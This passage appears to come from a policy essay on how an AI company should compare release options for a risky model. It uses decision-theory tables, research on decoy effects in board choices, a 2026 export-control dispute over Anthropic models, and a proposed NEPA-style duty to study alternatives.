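| People who hold the weights can switch off the classifiers | 224 |
| All 56 remaining staff-only combinations amount to withholding the model | 169 |
| Waiting without a test delays the benefits and leaves the harm unchanged | 97 |
| Waiting longer than the test takes delays the benefits further | 49 |
| The company has ruled out fine-tuning and weights for outsiders before the test | 34 |
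| Anyone with a bank card can be a paying customer, so that group is nearly the same as everyone | 23 |

The first two cuts remove impossible combinations, and the two about waiting remove dominated ones. The cut from 49 to 34 instead depends on a value judgement, so the board should make it openly. Someone should also check the assumptions behind the cuts. For example, a six-month wait would not be dominated if defenders used the extra three months to fix flaws.

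That leaves withholding and 22 kinds of release. But a release plan usually has more than one step, and 22 releases can form 22 × 21 = 462 two-step sequences. Most make little sense, such as giving everyone the full model and then restricting it to vetted users for no reason. In a useful sequence, the company learns something at each step that could change the next one. The company might end up with these five plans.

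| Plan | First step | Next step if the results are good | Next step if they are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users first | Vetted organisations use the full hosted model now | Everyone gets it after it passes the outside test | Vetted users keep it, and everyone else gets a limited variant |
| Limited variant first | Everyone uses a hosted version with dangerous subjects blocked | The company narrows the blocks and lifts some of them for vetted users | The company widens the blocks or closes access |
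| Testing first | Outsiders wait for the test | Everyone gets the full hosted model | The company withholds the model |
| Hosting, then open weights | Everyone uses the hosted model after it passes the test | The company publishes the weights after testing the most dangerous version an attacker could make | The company continues to host the model |
| Withhold | Only staff use the model | They continue to use it | The company stops using the model and deletes the weights |

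Open Education Alberta's *Developing Management Alternatives*, a guide to conservation planning, recommends including an alternative based on current practice as a point of reference. For an AI company, that alternative would be to withhold the new model and keep offering its existing ones.

### Options that can never win

The company can shorten the list further once it has estimates. In the board's worked example with the flawed test, each option has one value if the model is safe and another if it is dangerous. The last column shows when each option has the highest expected value.

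| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Best when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 130 | −1,870 | Below 2.4% |
| Release now | 100 | −700 | Never |
| Vetted users first | 90 | −210 | Between 2.4% and 5% |
| Limited variant | 85 | −115 | Between 5% and 42.5% |
| Testing first, test misses 30% | 80 | −216 | Never |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | Above 42.5% |

With a perfect test, testing first would only weakly dominate withholding, because the two options are equal if the model is dangerous. With the flawed test, the limited variant dominates testing first, because 85 is more than 80 if the model is safe and −115 is better than −216 if it is dangerous. Starting with vetted users also dominates testing first. The board can therefore drop testing first without agreeing on how likely the model is to be dangerous. It only needs to agree that the test misses more than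 about 16% of dangerous models, since below that rate testing first does better than the limited variant if the model is dangerous.

However, −216 is an average. The company loses nothing if the test catches the danger and 720 if the test misses it. If an analyst treats these as separate states, testing first beats the limited variant when the test works, so testing first is no longer dominated. The limited variant still has the higher expected value at any probability of danger. A board that decides by expected value can drop testing first from the list, but a board that uses other rules should keep it.

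No single option dominates releasing now, yet it is never the best choice. If the company used a lottery that gave a 25% chance of publishing the weights and a 75% chance of starting with vetted users, its average payoff would be 100 if the model was safe and −625 if it was dangerous. That is as good as releasing now if the model is safe and better if it is dangerous. Nobody would suggest deciding this way, but it shows that releasing now can't have the highest expected value.

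Before deleting a weak option, the company should check whether part of it is worth keeping. Open Education Alberta suggests combining the best aspects of different alternatives. Here, the company could test the limited variant before releasing it. If, as before, waiting reduces the benefit by a fifth and the test misses 30% of dangerous models, this combination is worth 68 if the model is safe and about −40 if it is dangerous. It beats every option in the table when the chance of danger is between about 18% and 63%. At *p* = 0.10, the company should still release the limited variant without waiting.

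### An extra option can change the winner

Some people don't trust any estimate of *p* and prefer a rule that doesn't need one, such as minimax regret. In a given state, an option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option on the list. Under this rule, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| List | Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
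|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Withhold | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| | Limited variant | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| Three options | Withhold | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| | Limited variant | 45 | 115 | 115 |
| | Open weights | 0 | 1,870 | 1,870 |

If the list contains only withholding and the limited variant, the rule favours withholding, whose largest regret is 85, compared with 115 for the limited variant. Adding open weights raises the largest regret from withholding to 130, and the rule then favours the limited variant. The result changes even though the company doesn't choose open weights and the other two options are the same as before.

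The same thing happens with all six options from the worked example. Adding open weights to the list would change the company's choice from withholding the model to releasing the limited variant. A manager who wanted the limited variant could therefore get it by proposing any option that would be worth more than 115 if the model is safe, no matter how disastrous that option would be if the model is unsafe.

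This kind of reversal can't happen with expected value, because each option's value depends only on its own figures. At *p* = 0.10, the limited variant is worth 65 and withholding is worth 0, whatever else is on the list. A board that prefers the regret rule can stop unacceptable options from changing its choice by removing them before it calculates any regrets. For example, if its ceiling on harm excludes open weights, that option can't affect the result.

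A new option is sometimes a good reason to reconsider the others. If the company's most cautious safety researcher proposes publishing the weights, the board may conclude that the model is less dangerous than it thought. The board should then lower its estimate of *p* and explain why.

### Decoys and middle options

Adding an option can also influence people who use no formal rule. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants. One pair was a beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and a beer at $2.60 with a rating of 70. The researchers could add a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40, that was clearly worse than the first beer but not clearly worse than the second.

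Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the share of the product that dominated it by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 cases. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured products had a share of 56% with decoys and 53% without. The researchers think some students repeated their earlier choices.

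A memo about a model release could contain a decoy too. A manager who wants the limited variant to be chosen over starting with vetted users could add a second variant with cruder filters, worth 82 if the model is safe and −180 if it is dangerous. The original variant dominates the new one, but starting with vetted users doesn't dominate it, so the addition may make the original look better.

People also tend to prefer an option in the middle. In an experiment with 372 students (Simonson, 1989, *Choice Based on Reasons*), a product's share of choices rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was the compromise between two extremes. 48% of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair when it was the middle option, compared with 26% when it was at one end. The effect appeared even when students knew that one of the extremes was unavailable. One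 battery's share was 66% when an unavailable battery put it in the middle, and 40% otherwise.

Simonson also told some students that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for their reasons. Among these students, a product's share was about 41 percentage points higher on average when the decoy was a worse version of that product rather than of its rival. The difference was about 24 points among students who expected confidentiality. Simonson attributes the larger effect to how easily people can defend choosing something that is plainly better than another option. Board members also have to defend their votes, so they may be more vulnerable to decoys than people choosing in private. The preference for middle options was not reliably stronger among the students who expected to be evaluated.

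Later researchers have disagreed about how common decoy effects are. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found none in 19 studies with more realistic choices, such as drinks that people could taste or hotel rooms they could see in photographs. Some decoys made the option they resembled less popular. When people chose between gambles and the researchers gave the odds as numbers, a decoy doubled the share of people choosing the gamble it resembled, from 14% to 28%. The share hardly changed when the researchers showed the odds as a shaded part of a wheel.

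Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the plan for a much larger study, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, before collecting data from 2,293 people. Decoys had a statistically reliable effect in 23 of the 24 formats tested, including some that used bar graphs. People chose the favoured product about 1.5 times as often as its rival. The effect was stronger with numbers than with graphs, and strongest when the decoy came first, followed by the favoured product.

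These results are compatible if decoys work mainly when people can easily compare quantities, which they can do with a bar graph but not with a taste of a drink. Board papers often score options in a table, which resembles the formats where decoys worked. But the experiments involved quick choices between consumer products, and directors with weeks to study a decision may be harder to sway.

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, although the size of the effect varied greatly with study design. But a longer list can lead people to choose more extreme options, as *Seemingly More Extreme* found in nine studies with 9,671 people. When several options are near the end of a range, each seems less extreme. A memo that listed three versions of open weights could therefore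 make immediate hosted release look like the cautious choice.

Boards can reduce these effects with little effort. Each director could score every option separately before seeing the whole list, and staff could move dominated and forbidden options to an appendix. Directors need the appendix to check that nobody removed a good option by mistake.

### Who writes the list?

A company's managers usually know the most about its model, so it makes sense for them to draft the list. But they also decide which options the staff investigate. If engineers spend six months preparing a public launch and an afternoon on trusted access, the launch will have a budget, test results and a date, while trusted access will look vague and risky. The board may then choose the launch even if trusted access would have been the better option with equal preparation.

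The order in which a board votes can matter as much as what is on the list. Consider three directors with these preferences.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limited variant | Vetted users first | Withhold |
| B | Vetted users first | Withhold | Limited variant |
| C | Withhold | Limited variant | Vetted users first |

One majority of directors prefers the limited variant to starting with vetted users, another prefers starting with vetted users to withholding, and a third majority prefers withholding to the limited variant. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the outcome by setting the order. If directors write down their full rankings before the first vote, they will at least see that the order decided the outcome.

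Directors can get a better list by asking people with different interests to draft options separately and then pooling the results, since each person will miss many good options. The group should include someone from outside the product team, and each serious option needs a supporter with time to develop it. Directors may also want a way to ask staff for options directly, since managers may screen what reaches the board. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, managers approve a risk report before it goes to the board.

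Outsiders have fewer ways to influence a company's list. Customers can ask for a version they can run privately, and researchers can propose deeper access, but people who might suffer from misuse have no obvious place in the process and often don't know that a decision is under way. Governments can represent them but also have their own interests.

### When a government removes an option

The US export control directive of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its customers. According to law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, AI developers and their customers should now consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

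Some options are available in an emergency only if a company has prepared for them. Blocking users outside the United States would not have satisfied the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls also covered "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country, according to the Commerce Department's letter of 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. A company that could reliably check nationality might have continued to serve Americans, but it would still have cut off defenders in allied countries.

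Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* mentions additional safeguards. But Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

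The dispute therefore ended with a public model that had an additional classifier, an option between the original release and withdrawal. If officials had told Anthropic at the start which safeguards would satisfy them, it could have compared adding those safeguards with withdrawing the models. Officials may have had good reasons for moving quickly, such as intelligence they couldn't share, but they could still have said what kind of change they wanted.

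The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so at first. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to licensing in practice. A limited release harms users less than a complete withdrawal, but such a request can leave outsiders unsure whether the company was free to refuse.

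A government has a legitimate reason to remove options, because a company doesn't bear most of the harm its model might do to others. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would be more useful if officials had to name the options they would accept as well as the one they were blocking.

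Governments can also add options. A company can't make release conditional on a government test unless a government has testers, and rivals may be unwilling to delay together unless a law binds them all.

### A duty to study alternatives

US environmental law offers a model for controlling which options are compared without dictating the choice. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives", according to the text published in March 2026 in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the sections that follow it. These alternatives must be technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. For a no-action alternative, the agency must also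 analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead.

Congress added these details in 2023. The earlier version required agencies only to describe "alternatives to the proposed action". In an early decision, a federal appeals court explained that the statement should cover alternatives that might change the balance of costs and benefits. The court saw two purposes, helping the agency decide and informing the public and other agencies.

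The duty is mainly procedural. Courts check whether an agency has taken a "hard look" at the consequences, not whether it made a wise choice. An agency can study a better alternative and still reject it, but others can then see what it rejected and ask why.

An agency could weaken the duty by defining its purpose narrowly. An AI company could do the same by stating its purpose as "to launch this model to the public in June". Delay, trusted access and withholding would then all fail to meet the purpose, and the company would have no alternatives left to study. If it said its purpose was to help users at an acceptable risk, it would have to consider all three. Any law for AI developers should therefore either state the purpose or let a regulator approve it.

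An agency or company could also list token alternatives designed to lose. We can't tell from the wording of the law how often this happens, but a reviewer can best check for it by asking which plausible assumptions would make each alternative the best option. In the worked example, withholding is best if the chance of danger is above 42.5%, and open weights are best if it is below 2.4%, so both are real alternatives for someone who takes those probabilities seriously. Immediate release to everyone is never the best option. If the company had proposed the limited variant and listed immediate release as its only alternative, the board would have learned very little from the comparison.

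A similar duty for AI developers could apply only to models that reach a danger threshold in the company's own framework. Before releasing such a model, the company would write a statement comparing at least these options:

- the release it proposes;
- withholding the model, including what users would lose and what rivals and attackers would do anyway;
- a release that it could reverse, to fewer people or with fewer capabilities;
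- a delay or conditional release, with the test or safeguard that would justify waiting.

For each option, the AI company would give its estimates, explain which parts it could not undo, and describe the evidence that would change its choice. It would send the full statement to a regulator and publish a version without details that could help attackers. Older federal guidance on environmental statements told agencies to consider reasonable alternatives even if the applicant couldn't carry them out itself. By the same principle, the company might have to consider letting an independent body run its vetting.

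The duty would take time, and a company could fill hundreds of pages to protect itself from lawsuits without thinking any harder. A page limit and an early deadline would help. If the company had to submit a first version of the list before training, it could still leave out hazardous data or prepare separate modules for vetted users, but by the week of the launch it would be too late to do either.
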